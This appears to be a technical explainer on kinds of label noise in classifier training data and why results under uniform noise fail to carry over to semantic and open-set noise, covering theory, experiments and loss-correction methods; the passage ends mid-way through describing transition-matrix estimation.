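# Uniform, Semantic and Open-Set Label Noise: Why Results on One Kind Often Fail on Another

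## What are uniform, semantic and open-set label noise?

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning system. Most research on it concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a label naming its class. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, over many passes through the examples, until its answers agree with the labels. This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct, so if a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", training will push the classifier towards answering "dog" for it.

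The noise rate is the share of training examples whose label is wrong. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for real datasets. Researchers measure how much these errors harm a classifier by testing its accuracy on a separate clean test set, whose labels they trust. If the test labels contained the same errors, a classifier that had learned the annotators' mistakes would score higher for repeating them.

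Researchers mostly study label noise by deliberately adding errors to a well-labelled dataset, so that they know which labels are wrong. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. It contains a few mistakes of its own, but far fewer than researchers usually add. Methods for adding errors differ in how they select the examples to corrupt and in how they corrupt them.

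### Errors that ignore the picture

Uniform noise is the simplest kind. Let K be the number of classes and r the noise rate. Every example keeps its true label with probability 1 − r, and otherwise receives one of the other K − 1 labels, each with the same chance:

p(noisy label = j | true label = i) = 1 − r if j = i, and r/(K − 1) if j ≠ i.

With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, a cat image keeps the label "cat" with probability 60%, and each of the nine wrong labels has a probability of about 4.4%, so "truck" is as likely as "dog".

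These probabilities form a K-by-K transition matrix T. Entry T(i,j) is the probability that an example of true class i has label j, so each row adds up to 1. Under uniform noise, every diagonal entry is 1 − r and all the other entries are equal. If the off-diagonal entries differ, for example because dogs are mislabeled as cats more often than as fish, the noise is class-conditional. In the extreme case, mislabeled examples of a given class all get the same wrong label. The usual CIFAR-10 version, described in *NLNL* (2019), relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats. The other five classes keep their labels, so flipping 40% of the labels in the affected classes mislabels only 20% of the training set.

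Class-conditional noise still does not depend on the individual picture. A sharp portrait of a cat and a brown smudge in long grass have the same odds of ending up as "dog", because both are cats. That assumption gives a convenient formula, which Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014), in *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, used for image classifiers:

p(noisy label = j | x) = Σᵢ T(i,j) · p(true label = i | x).

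The noisy label depends on the input x only through x's true class. Anyone who knows T can therefore work out which noisy labels to expect for any picture, and can often infer the true labels from the noisy ones.

### Errors that depend on the picture

Real mistakes tend to fall on difficult examples. Instance-dependent noise allows for this by making the probability of each wrong label depend on the example x as well as its true label, written p(noisy label | x, true label), so two cat pictures can have quite different chances of being mislabeled. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce this noise by degrading pictures by known amounts and having a pool of trained classifiers vote on the labels. In one of their examples, the contrast of a dog photograph is lowered in steps, and the fur, snout and ears fade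 until little but a silhouette remains. Cats and dogs have similar outlines, so "cat" becomes the plausible label.

Semantic noise is a form of instance-dependent noise in which the labels are the predictions of a single trained model. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2019) introduced "semantic" noisy labels from a machine labeller as a more realistic test than random flips. If g is the labelling model, the noisy label of x is g(x), which is wrong whenever it differs from the true class. The labels are deterministic once g is trained, and the noise rate is the share of examples that g mislabels. Lee and colleagues drew a graph linking each class to the one their labeller most often confused it with, and in it "cat" points to "dog" rather than "car".

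A transition matrix can always summarise a labelling model's errors, but it doesn't record which examples the model mislabels. Suppose the model labels 30% of cats "dog", so the matrix entry T(cat, dog) is 0.3. Class-conditional noise with the same entry would mislabel a random 30% of cats. The model instead mislabels a specific 30%, probably the ones that look most like dogs to it, and labels the others correctly every time. Two datasets can therefore have the same transition matrix and still present a learner with very different problems.

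### Pictures that belong to no class

In uniform, class-conditional and semantic noise, every mislabelled input belongs to one of the known classes, so a correct label exists. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, called this closed-set noise and contrasted it with open-set noise, where the input belongs to none of the classes. In their example dataset, which has two classes, jasmine and cat, a cat labelled "jasmine" is a closed-set error, while a zoo map labelled "cat" is an open-set error because neither label is correct. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had made much the same distinction four years earlier, using the terms "label flips" and "outliers", but the later terms caught on.

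Closed-set noise changes only the labels, while open-set noise changes the inputs. With open-set noise, a training example comes from the true distribution of pictures and labels with probability 1 − r. With probability r, the picture comes from some outside distribution and its label is one of the K known ones.

The ordinary transition matrix has no row for such a picture, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a class K + 1 for outliers, whose row gives each of the K real labels a probability of 1/K. But no training example carries the label K + 1, so that column of the matrix is all zeros and the matrix has no inverse. As a result, a picture that is certainly an outlier produces the same distribution of noisy labels as one that is equally likely to belong to any of the K classes, and no amount of such data can distinguish the two. To fix this, they added some outside images labelled K + 1,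 which are usually easy to find.

### Three recipes and one cat

Take one CIFAR-10 training image, a tabby curled up in the grass, and a target noise rate of 40%.

Uniform noise at a 40% rate gives new labels to 2,000 randomly chosen images out of the 5,000 in each training class, with each new label drawn evenly from the other nine classes. About 222 cats are labeled "dog", and about 222 are labeled "truck". The tabby has a 60% chance of staying "cat". If its label changes, it may become "ship", and it keeps that label throughout training because the draw happens only once.

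Semantic noise takes more work. Lee and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Set aside 5% of the training images (2,500 of the 50,000) with their correct labels.
2. Train a network on those images alone. Because it has seen so few examples, it will be a mediocre classifier.
3. Let this network label the other 47,500 images and discard their true labels.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the machine-labelled images.

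The noise rate here depends on the labeller's accuracy and isn't set directly. The three network designs that Lee and colleagues tried as labellers had error rates of 32%, 34% and 38%. The tabby's label now depends on its appearance, so it is very unlikely to be labelled a "ship". If its brown colour and rounded outline resemble those of the dogs in the small clean sample, the labeller will call it a "dog", and may well do the same with other curled-up brown cats.

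Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, extended this method to a pool of labelling models. They trained the pool on roughly half of the data, varying the network design, the length of training and other settings, and used it to label the other half. Each training example gets its label from one model chosen at random. The labels are therefore partly random again, but the probabilities depend on the image, so if nine models in ten recognise the tabby, it has a 90% chance of keeping its cat label. By choosing weaker or stronger models, they made pools of ten with error rates of 13.0%, 21.7% and 52.4%.

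To create open-set noise, Wang and colleagues replaced some training images with outside images, keeping the labels and the number of images per class unchanged. The replacements came from CIFAR-100, a downsized ImageNet and photographs of house numbers, and they used only images from outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. They also tried replacements made by corrupting CIFAR-10 images beyond recognition, for instance by setting 75% of an image to black or white. With this method, the tabby either stays in the training set with its correct label or is replaced, perhaps by a chair labeled "cat".

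The recipes therefore leave different numbers of usable images. At 40% uniform noise, all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are still in the training set, but 20,000 of them are mislabelled. At 40% open-set noise, only 30,000 remain, and relabelling cannot recover the other 20,000. The semantic recipe loses the images used to train the labeller, which is a small loss if they are 5% of the dataset and a large one if they are half.

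### Two ways to count a noise rate

"40% uniform noise" can mean two different things. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each image, with probability p, a label drawn at random from all the classes. Since the true class is among them, some "corrupted" labels come out right. *NLNL* calls this inclusive noise, and calls it exclusive when the draw leaves out the true class. The conversion, which appears in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), is

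r = (K − 1)p/K.

Under inclusive counting, nominal noise rates of 10%, 30% and 50% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, correspond to true rates of 9%, 27% and 45%. The gap shrinks as the number of classes grows. A nominal 50% means a true rate of 25% with two classes and 49.5% with a hundred.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) chose exclusive counting in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* because it makes the stated number the actual share of wrong labels. Both conventions remain in use, and *DivideMix* (2020) gives a separate comparison for noise whose random draw excludes the true label. A paper's definition does not always make clear which convention applies. *PropMix* (2021) and *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) both say in words that the draw includes the true label, but then give the exclusive formula. On CIFAR-10, a stated rate of 80% means that 80% of labels are wrong under the exclusive convention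 but 72% under the inclusive one, or 4 wrong labels per correct one compared with about 2.6.

### Many names for the same noise

The vocabulary is just as unsettled.

| Kind of noise | Other names | What decides the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | symmetric, random, noise completely at random | a draw with equal odds |
| Class-conditional | asymmetric, label-dependent, noise at random; "pair" or "flip" noise if each class has only one wrong label | the true class |
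| Instance-dependent | noise not at random | the individual input, along with its class |
| Semantic | machine-generated labels, pseudo-labels | a trained model's reading of the input |
| Open-set | out-of-distribution noise, outliers | no correct label exists among the classes |

Three of these terms vary in meaning between papers. "Flip" means pair noise in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues used "label flip" for every closed-set error. The meaning of "semantic" has also broadened. *PropMix* applies it to any flipping that depends on both the class and the image, whether or not a model made the labels, and *Forget or Fine-tune?* lists the same kind of noise as instance-dependent. "Asymmetric" usually means the fixed set of CIFAR-10 label changes, such as truck to automobile, which is only one of many kinds of asymmetric noise and a rather artificial one.

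Jiang and colleagues also call synthetic noise "blue" and wrong labels found on the web "red", after the pills in the film *The Matrix*, where the red pill stands for the truth about reality. The blue noise in their experiments is uniform. Red noise mixes several kinds, so it does not fit any single row of the table.

### Where the noise comes from

*A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) lists several sources of label error. The closest to uniform noise is a recording slip, such as an accidental click. The others are images too poor to judge, experts' mistakes, and disagreement between experts, which all depend on the image. Cordeiro and Carneiro think uniform noise is unlikely to represent a realistic case, but it remains the main baseline in experiments. It is convenient because it takes a few lines of code and researchers can set the noise rate to any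 value.

Machine-made labels are now common. Lee and colleagues cite Open Images, a public photograph collection with 70 million of them. Large language models have since made such labels routine for text, and *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) describes social scientists who rely on them for large collections of documents, often with no means of validating them. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama-3-70b label a dataset of semantic relations without any worked examples, and about half of its labels were wrong. Uniform noise at the same rate affected every class about equally. The language model's errors were semantic noise, since it did much better on some classes than on others and its wrong answers followed the relations between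 classes. Other language models produced similar patterns.

Web search is the main source of open-set noise. A common way to collect pictures of cats is to type "cat" into an image search engine and label every result a cat. Jiang and colleagues did this on a large scale and had three to five workers judge whether the label was correct for each of 212,588 images. The wrong images resembled the true class more than randomly mislabelled ones do, and they came from an open vocabulary, well beyond the classes of the dataset. The workers answered only yes or no, so their judgements do not separate wrong images that belong to another known class from those that belong to none. Sanchez, Guis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Classification with Noisy Labels*, encountered open-set noise when training systems to recognise actors' faces, because the footage contains many people who are not in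 their database.

### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

Many methods for coping with label noise rely on the order in which neural networks learn. Networks can memorise individual wrong labels that follow no pattern. When Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, several standard networks still learned the training set perfectly or nearly so, while their test accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing. When only some of the labels are random, the fitting happens in stages. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then declined as they fitted the random ones. Over the same period, the share of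 images whose predicted class would change after a tiny alteration of the pixels rose steeply, which suggests that the networks were fitting their decision boundaries to single examples. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) adds that, early in training, a network predicts the true class for many mislabelled examples, and proves that the two phases, early learning and then memorisation, also occur in simple linear models.

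Papers on label noise therefore often report both peak accuracy (the best test result at any point in training) and final accuracy (the result at the end). A large gap between them is a sign of memorisation. The order of learning also suggests a way to find wrong labels. Examples that still have a high loss partway through training, meaning that the network's answer disagrees strongly with the given label, are probably mislabelled. Small-loss selection keeps only the rest, and *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the idea behind it as a cornerstone of a vast number of algorithms. Cordeiro and Carneiro note that difficult examples with correct labels also have a high loss, and that some mislabelled examples have a low one.

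How easily a network memorises wrong labels depends on the kind of noise. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) had human annotators relabel CIFAR-10 and compared their errors with synthetic errors that had the same transition matrix. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, which the paper attributes to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images. When wrong labels follow from how an image looks, they form a pattern that a network may learn early, along with the correct labels. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) reports that, as a result, methods that rely on networks fitting clean labels first are often more effective against random noise than against class-dependent or instance-dependent noise.

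## Why can a classifier learn through heavy uniform noise but not through a labelling model's mistakes?

The best answer for any input is the class with the highest true probability, and a classifier that always gives this answer, called Bayes optimal, has the lowest possible error rate. A classifier trained on noisy labels can at best learn how probable each noisy label is for each input. That is enough to find the best answer if the most probable noisy label is also the most probable true label. Uniform noise keeps the two the same up to very high noise rates, but a labelling model's mistakes make them differ at every input where they occur.

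### Forty per cent against seven

Write p_k(x) for the probability that input x truly belongs to class k, and q_k(x) for the probability that its noisy label is k. Under uniform noise, an example can end up with label k in two ways. Either it belongs to class k and kept its label, or it belongs to another class and the random draw landed on k. Adding the two gives

q_k(x) = (1 − r) · p_k(x) + r/(K − 1) · (1 − p_k(x)) = r/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1)) · p_k(x).

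Uniform noise multiplies every class's probability by the same number and adds the same constant. The classes therefore stay in the same order of probability as long as the multiplier is positive, which means r < (K − 1)/K. At r = (K − 1)/K the multiplier is zero, so all labels are equally likely for every input and carry no information.

With ten classes, the true class remains the most likely label as long as the uniform noise rate is below 90%. At 60% noise, a picture that is certainly a cat is labelled "cat" with probability 0.40 and given each other label with probability 0.067. Most cats are mislabelled, but "cat" is still six times as common as any other label. A picture that is 70% likely to be a cat and 30% likely to be a dog is labelled "cat" with probability 0.30, "dog" with probability 0.17 and each remaining label with probability 0.067. The noise shrinks the gap between cat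 and dog to a third of its original size, but "cat" is still the more likely label.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a corresponding theorem about training in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If a learning method is consistent, meaning that its estimates of the noisy-label probabilities converge to the true values as the data grow, then its accuracy converges to that of the Bayes optimal classifier for any r below (K − 1)/K. This holds even if r is unknown and nobody corrects for the noise. Some loss functions designed for noisy labels use the same symmetry.

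### Flips to a single class

The true label leads by 0.40 to 0.067 because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. If all mislabelled cats become "dog", a 40% noise rate leaves "cat" at 0.60 and "dog" at 0.40, and a 60% rate reverses these probabilities. With this kind of noise, the true label leads only while the noise rate is below 50%, however many classes there are. If the errors fall evenly on s wrong classes at noise rate r, each has probability r/s, and the true label leads while r < s/(s + 1).

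Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call this limit the tipping point. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with class-conditional noise of this kind, using several noise-handling methods. One of them, CleanLab, removes the examples it judges to be mislabelled. Its test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Wrong classes per true class | Tipping point | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
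|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88.4 | 83.4 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 88.9 | 86.3 | 73.1 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 88.9 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 50.7 |

In each row, accuracy collapses close to the tipping point. The 4.5% is worse than the 10% expected from guessing because the network has learned the wrong class for most pictures. With five wrong classes at 80% noise, the true label is still more common than any wrong one, but only by 0.20 to 0.16, and accuracy has already dropped a long way.

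### A label that is always "dog"

Under uniform noise, a learner can find the true label by pooling many labels for similar pictures, since the errors scatter and the correct labels accumulate. A labelling model's errors accumulate too, because it gives the same picture the same label every time. If it labels a tabby curled up in the grass as a dog, then q_dog = 1 and q_cat = 0 for that picture, and a thousand more copies would bring a thousand more "dog" labels.

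In the earlier example of a model that labels 30% of cats "dog", the most probable label is therefore wrong for those cats. Class-conditional noise with the same transition matrix gives every cat a 30% chance of being labelled "dog", so the most probable label for each one is still "cat".

### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, developed a measure that covers all these cases. The relative signal strength at an input x compares how far the leading label is ahead in the noisy probabilities with how far it is ahead in the true ones:

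M(x) = min over j of [max_i q_i(x) − q_j(x)] / [max_i p_i(x) − p_j(x)],

where 0/0 counts as infinite. Two of their examples have three classes, which could be bird, cat and dog. In both, the input is certainly a cat, so p = (0, 1, 0).

- If q = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the closest rival is "bird", and M = (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. The best answer is still "cat", with less certainty.
- If q = (0, 0, 1), the leading noisy label is "dog". Taking j = dog makes the numerator 1 − 1 = 0, so M = 0.

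In general, M is above zero exactly when the most probable noisy label is also a most probable true label. Under uniform noise the constant r/(K − 1) cancels out of the formula, and M equals 1 − rK/(K − 1) at every input that has a preferred class. For clear pictures in ten classes, the definition gives these values:

| Noise | Signal strength | Share of inputs with none |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 60% | 0.33 everywhere | 0% |
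| Uniform, 80% | 0.11 everywhere | 0% |
| Flips to one class, 40% | 0.20 everywhere | 0% |
| Flips to one class, 60% | 0 everywhere | 100% |
| Labelling model, 40% wrong | 1 where it is right, 0 where it is wrong | 40% |

Uniform noise weakens the signal a little at every input, whereas semantic noise leaves it intact at most inputs and removes it completely at the rest.

### Noise that costs data and noise that costs accuracy

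Zhu and colleagues consider all classification problems in which the signal strength exceeds some value κ on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. For any learning method that uses n noisy examples and nothing else, there is a problem in this family on which its expected error exceeds the Bayes optimal error by at least

(K − 1)/K · ε + a term of order (1/κ) · √(1/n).

More data shrinks the second term but not the first, which does not depend on n. The proof uses an input that occurs with probability ε and always has label 1, whatever its true class. The label is therefore independent of the true class, so on this input a learner can do no better than guess among the K classes, which fails with probability (K − 1)/K. This input behaves like a picture that a fixed labelling model mislabels.

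The matching upper bound concerns noise-ignorant training, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels. Its expected excess error is at most

ε + a term of order (1/κ) · √(V/n), up to logarithmic factors,

where V measures how rich the set of available classifiers is. The argument splits the inputs in two. On the weak-signal part, the classifier may be wrong every time, which costs at most ε. On the rest, any excess error on the true labels is at most 1/κ times the excess error on the noisy ones, and ordinary learning theory bounds the latter. The two results differ by ε/K in the irreducible term, because in the lower bound the learner knows where the weak region is and can guess at random there.

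In these formulas, uniform noise below its limit gives an ε of zero and a small κ, so n has to grow with 1/κ² to keep the second term at a fixed size. With ten classes, 60% noise requires about nine times as much data as clean labels, and 80% noise requires 81 times as much. For a labelling model on clear pictures, κ can be close to 1, so no extra data is needed, but ε equals the noise rate. Lee and colleagues' labellers, with error rates of 32% to 38%, would have a worst-case floor of 29% to 34% excess error.

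The lower bound is a worst-case result. It applies to the hardest problem in the family, where the rest of the data contains no clue to the true class of the misread inputs. Real networks tend to learn solutions that treat similar pictures alike, so they can sometimes recover a cat that the labeller misread if it got most similar cats right. Knowing how the labels were corrupted also helps. With 60% flips to a single known class, the signal strength is zero everywhere, but anyone who knows the transition matrix can correct for the flips by inverting it. So the result that noise-ignorant training is nearly optimal means that no method does much better across the whole family, though a method with the right assumptions may do better on a particular dataset.

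*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for two classes. It proves that every method has an excess error of at least ρ/16 on some problem, where ρ is an upper bound on the sum of the two flip probabilities at any input. It also proves that, when the loss simply counts errors, training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most 3ρ plus a term that shrinks with more data. Together, the bounds show that the damage is proportional to ρ but give only a rough idea of its size, because their constants are far apart and the upper bound is uninformative once ρ exceeds a third.

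Their proof shows why more data fails. With ρ = 0.5, an input could be truly positive with probability 2/3 in one world and 1/3 in another, so the right answer is "positive" in the first and "negative" in the second. If a quarter of its positive labels flip to negative in the first world, and a quarter of its negative labels flip to positive in the second, the noisy label is positive exactly half the time in both. If the two worlds agree everywhere else, no amount of noisy data can distinguish them.

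### When noise does no harm at all

Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if, at every input, the best answer is the same under the noisy labels as under the true ones. Two theorems give the conditions for this.

If every input has a single certain true class, a classifier is immune to label noise exactly when, at every input, the true label is more probable than any single wrong label. The noise can therefore depend on the input, and with ten classes its rate can be up to 90%. A labelling model that makes any errors fails this condition, because it gives the wrong label with probability 1 at each input it mislabels.

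The condition is much stricter if the true classes may be uncertain. For noise to be harmless whatever the true probabilities are, it must be uniform at every input, although its rate may vary between inputs. Suppose 20% of cats are mislabelled "dog" while dogs keep their labels. A picture that is 55% likely to be a cat and 45% likely to be a dog then gets the label "cat" with probability 0.44 and "dog" with probability 0.56, so the most likely label switches from cat to dog at a noise rate far below 50%. Any noise that favours some wrong classes over others will do this to some borderline pictures. Earlier work had shown that uniform noise is sufficient for immunity, and Zhu and colleagues showed that it is also necessary.

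Human errors seem to lie between uniform noise and a labelling model's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues estimated the signal strength for the noisiest set of human labels in CIFAR-10N, the human-relabelled version of CIFAR-10. In that set, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. They trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, and used their outputs as estimates of p and q. By this estimate, at most about 4% of inputs have no signal, whereas a labelling model with the same noise rate would leave 40% of clear pictures with no signal. The 4% figure is probably somewhat low, since a linear classifier smooths over errors on individual pictures.

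### Where the errors fall

Two datasets with the same noise rate can therefore affect a classifier very differently if their errors are spread differently over the inputs. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the true label is still by far the most common everywhere. If they all fall on the same 15% of the inputs, two thirds of the labels there are wrong, and if those wrong labels agree with each other, the prediction that best fits the labels in that region is the wrong one.

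Oyen and colleagues tested this by training a small network on artificial data, with ten classes of points in a plane and 100 training points per class. They varied where the label errors fell. In one version, every point had the same chance of a wrong label. In another, the points nearest the decision boundaries (the lines where the best answer changes from one class to another) were the most likely to be mislabelled, and in a third, the points farthest from the boundaries were.

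The third version did the most damage, and accuracy fell significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. Errors near a true boundary do less harm because the classes are almost equally probable there. If a network learns "dog" for a picture that is 55% likely to be a cat, it loses ten percentage points of accuracy on such pictures. If it learns "dog" for a clear cat, it loses all its accuracy on such pictures. Concentrated errors far from the boundary can create a false boundary, with a region of clear cats on the wrong side. When every point was equally likely to be mislabelled and only the choice of wrong label depended on the point's position, the result was statistically indistinguishable from class-conditional noise, so the damage depended on which points were mislabelled.

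Semantic noise from a weak labelling model is not confined to borderline images. Good networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so most of the images that a labelling model with a 32% error rate gets wrong can't be truly ambiguous.

The effect also appeared on real images, but less consistently. Oyen and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels based on how close each picture was to the average of other classes, using a simple encoding of visual similarity. With two possible wrong classes and 60% noise, CleanLab reached 56.9% accuracy, against 73.1% under class-conditional noise. At 40% noise, the figures were 84.3% and 86.3%. With one possible wrong class and 60% noise, CleanLab did better on the picture-dependent noise, reaching 32.1% against 21.7%. This fits the theory, because class-conditional noise past the tipping point changes the best answer for every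 picture, while picture-dependent noise leaves it unchanged for some. In the paper's artificial data, the gap between the two kinds of noise also narrowed as the number of classes grew.

Open-set noise needs a different argument, because an image that belongs to none of the classes has no true label that could remain the most probable one.

### What the theory leaves out

So far, this section has described what the labels allow an ideal learner to do. Priebe and colleagues found that the test accuracy of convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell only slowly under uniform noise until the noise neared the 90% limit. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a two-layer network on MNIST. But when they trained ResNet-50, a much larger standard network, from scratch on CIFAR images, its accuracy fell steadily as uniform noise increased, even well below the limit.

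The reason is memorisation. Each CIFAR-10 picture has only one noisy label, drawn once, so a network never sees proportions such as "0.40 cat, 0.067 truck" for any single picture. It has to infer them by pooling similar pictures, and a network that fits each label separately does not pool. The upper bound for noise-ignorant training accounts for this through V, which measures the richness of the available classifiers. If a network can fit any labelling of its n training examples, V is at least n, and the bound is too weak to guarantee anything. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each. The Inception network they trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had about 1.6 million parameters.

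Zhu and colleagues' remedy was to train only a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained without the noisy labels, and this also gave very good results on the human labels of CIFAR-N. The result is consistent with the theory, since a linear classifier is too simple to memorise much. A separate question is why large networks generalise well on clean labels when they could fit any labels, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle.

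### Do networks withstand massive noise or succumb to it?

Two papers seem to contradict each other on uniform noise. As Zhang and colleagues raised the share of random labels in CIFAR-10, their networks still fit every label, but test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported over 90% test accuracy on MNIST with 100 random labels for every clean one, and over 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per clean one.

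Jiang and colleagues noticed the conflict and attributed it to a slight difference in the noise distribution. In fact the distributions can be identical. What differs is whether the random labels replace the clean ones or come on top of them. Zhang and colleagues replaced labels, so more noise meant fewer clean examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept every clean example and added noisy ones. Take nine random labels for each clean one on CIFAR-10:

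| | Replacing labels | Adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with a guaranteed clean label | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Examples with a random label | 45,000 | 450,000 |
| Correct labels, including lucky draws | 9,500 (19%) | 95,000 (19%) |
| Labels per image | 1 | 10 |

In both columns the true label has a probability of 19% and every other label 9%, so the most probable label is right. The second column has ten times as many examples to learn it from. Even in Rolnick and colleagues' most extreme setting, with 100 random labels per clean one on MNIST, the true label is still the most probable, at 10.9% compared with 9.9% for each wrong label.

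Their own experiments suggest that the number of clean examples is the decisive factor. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. Overall, the number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to clean labels. The bounds predict nearly the same growth. With α random labels per clean one, κ is 1/(1 + α), so the total number of examples must grow in proportion to (1 + α)² and the number of clean ones in proportion to 1 + α. Going from ten noisy labels per clean one to fifty should therefore multiply the clean examples needed by 51/11, or about 4.6. The measured factor was about 5.

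Rolnick and colleagues also chose the best of several learning rates for each noise level, whereas Zhang and colleagues left their settings unchanged. Rolnick and colleagues found that lower rates generally worked better as the noise increased, and that larger batches (the groups of examples over which training averages each update) made a network more robust, probably because the updates from random labels roughly cancel out within a batch.

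Repeated images are an unlikely explanation on MNIST, even though a network can't memorise ten contradictory labels for one picture. Rolnick and colleagues used 2,500 clean labels and drew the noisy examples either from the same 2,500 images or from new ones, and the results were essentially the same. The check does not cover CIFAR-10, where ResNet-50 memorises more readily.

Neither paper tested a labelling model. Rolnick and colleagues skewed their random labels towards particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels per clean one on MNIST, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. It made little difference whether the skew favoured classes that networks easily confuse. But those labels depended only on a picture's true class, and the clean copy of each training image guaranteed that its true label remained the most probable one. A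 dataset labelled entirely by a model has no such guarantee, and labelling more pictures with the same model repeats the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate.

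## What do the main noise-handling methods assume about the noise?

In the worst case, no method that uses only noisy labels can do much better than training that ignores the noise. Noise-handling methods do better on particular datasets by assuming something about the errors, for example that a transition matrix describes them or that a network learns them late in training. Most of these assumptions fit uniform noise, but a labelling model's mistakes violate nearly all of them, because a learner can't distinguish a wrong label shared by many similar pictures from a correct one.

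For an input x, the classifier outputs probabilities f_1(x), …, f_K(x) that add up to 1. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which for an example labelled k is ℓ_k = −log f_k(x). This loss is zero when the classifier gives the label probability 1, and it grows without limit as f_k(x) approaches zero.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, assume class-conditional noise and a transition matrix T that has an inverse. They offer two corrections. Forward correction converts the network's output into a prediction of the noisy label, and compares that with the label in the dataset:

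forward loss for label j = −log Σᵢ T(i,j) · f_i(x).

Backward correction leaves the output alone and mixes the ordinary losses, using the inverse matrix:

backward loss for label j = Σᵢ T⁻¹(j,i) · ℓ_i.

Take three classes, with 30% of cats mislabelled "dog" and all other labels correct:

| True class | Labelled "bird" | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
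| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose 30% of cats are labelled "dog", and the network gives a picture the probabilities 0.1 for bird, 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Under forward correction, the predicted chance of the label "dog" is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.48. If the label is "dog", the loss is 0.73, compared with 1.20 without correction, so the network is penalised less for favouring "cat". Over many clear pictures of cats, 70% labelled "cat" and 30% "dog", the forward loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 1. Without correction, the network would learn to give 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to dog.

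Backward correction assigns a loss of 1.43ℓ_cat − 0.43ℓ_dog to the label "cat" and ℓ_dog to the label "dog". For the same output, these losses are 0.21 and 1.20. A picture of a cat is labeled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, so its average loss is 0.51, which is exactly the cross-entropy loss for the correct label.

Patrini and colleagues proved that both results hold in general. The backward loss, averaged over the noise, equals the clean loss for every possible prediction. For the forward loss, they proved only that the best classifier under noisy labels is also the best under clean ones. Forward correction still did better in most of their experiments, and they suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical trouble. This could happen with uniform noise, where the inverse matrix magnifies the differences between losses by 1/(1 − rK/(K − 1)), which for ten classes is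 3 at 60% noise and 9 at 80%.

T is usually unknown, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels without correction.
2. For each class i, find the picture to which this network gives the highest probability of label i, and treat it as a "perfect example" that certainly belongs to class i.
3. Read off the network's probabilities for all K labels on that picture, and use them as row i of T.

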